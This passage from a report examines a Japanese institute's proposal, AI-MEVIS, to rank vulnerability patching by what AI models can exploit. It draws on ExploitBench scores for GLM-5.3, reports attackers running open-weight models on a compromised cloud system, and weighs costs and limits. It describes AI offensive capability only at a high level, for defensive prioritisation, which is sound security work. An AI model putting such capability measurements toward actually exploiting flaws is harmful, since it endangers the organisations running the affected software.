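The institute also proposes a use for such results. Security teams have more vulnerabilities than they have time to repair, and the number is growing. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese AI company, cites US government figures showing that submissions to the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. A Japanese database registered nearly twice as many entries in its latest quarter as in the same quarter a year earlier.

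Security teams now use several public guides to decide which flaws to fix first. CVSS rates a flaw's technical severity, KEV lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon. None of them measures what a particular AI model can do with the flaw. The institute thinks this information is becoming relevant because attackers can run open-weight models themselves. In one reported case, attackers installed such a model in a cloud system they had taken over.

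Under the proposal, which the institute calls AI-MEVIS, a team would start from a task in which a new model had shown a new ability. It would:

1. Check the submitted code and the records to find out which weakness the model really used.
2. Find out whether the organisation runs the affected version of the product, whether outsiders can reach it and whether someone has already installed the repair.
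3. Decide whether to investigate further or take other measures, and in what order.

The AI result is only one factor in that decision. The institute also warns against postponing a repair just because a model did poorly in a test. This advice is sensible, because the institute had just seen a score rise from 0.61 to 8.34.

The idea is reasonable, but ExploitBench alone could not support it. The benchmark covers 41 flaws in one component, while a company's backlog may contain thousands of flaws across hundreds of products. At $16.57 each, running GLM-5.3 on 1,000 flaws would cost about $17,000, which many large organisations could afford. Building a reliable automatic grader for each product would probably cost far more.

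Someone would also have to decide which results make a flaw urgent. If GLM-5.3 reaching level 3 were enough, 31 of the 41 flaws would be urgent, which would hardly help a team choose between them. Requiring level 1 would reduce the number to eight, but would leave out flaws that the model might fully exploit with a few more attempts. The results also become outdated quickly. Z.ai went from a model with no level 1 results to one with eight in about two months.

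Sakana AI argues that faster sorting and patching are necessary but won't reduce the overall risk enough. It cites a review in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found that many attackers exploit well-known, straightforward weaknesses. Sakana AI would put more effort into keeping those weaknesses out of new software. This is compatible with the Japanese institute's proposal, but suggests that a ranking based on difficult browser exploits could draw attention away from simpler flaws that attackers already use.

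The institute says it has not tested whether AI-MEVIS improves priorities. Researchers could test this by ranking all the flaws disclosed in one month twice, once with results from AI models and once without. After a year, they could check which ranking had placed the exploited flaws nearer the top. They would have to allow for the ranking's own influence, because attackers may leave a flaw alone once enough organisations have repaired it.
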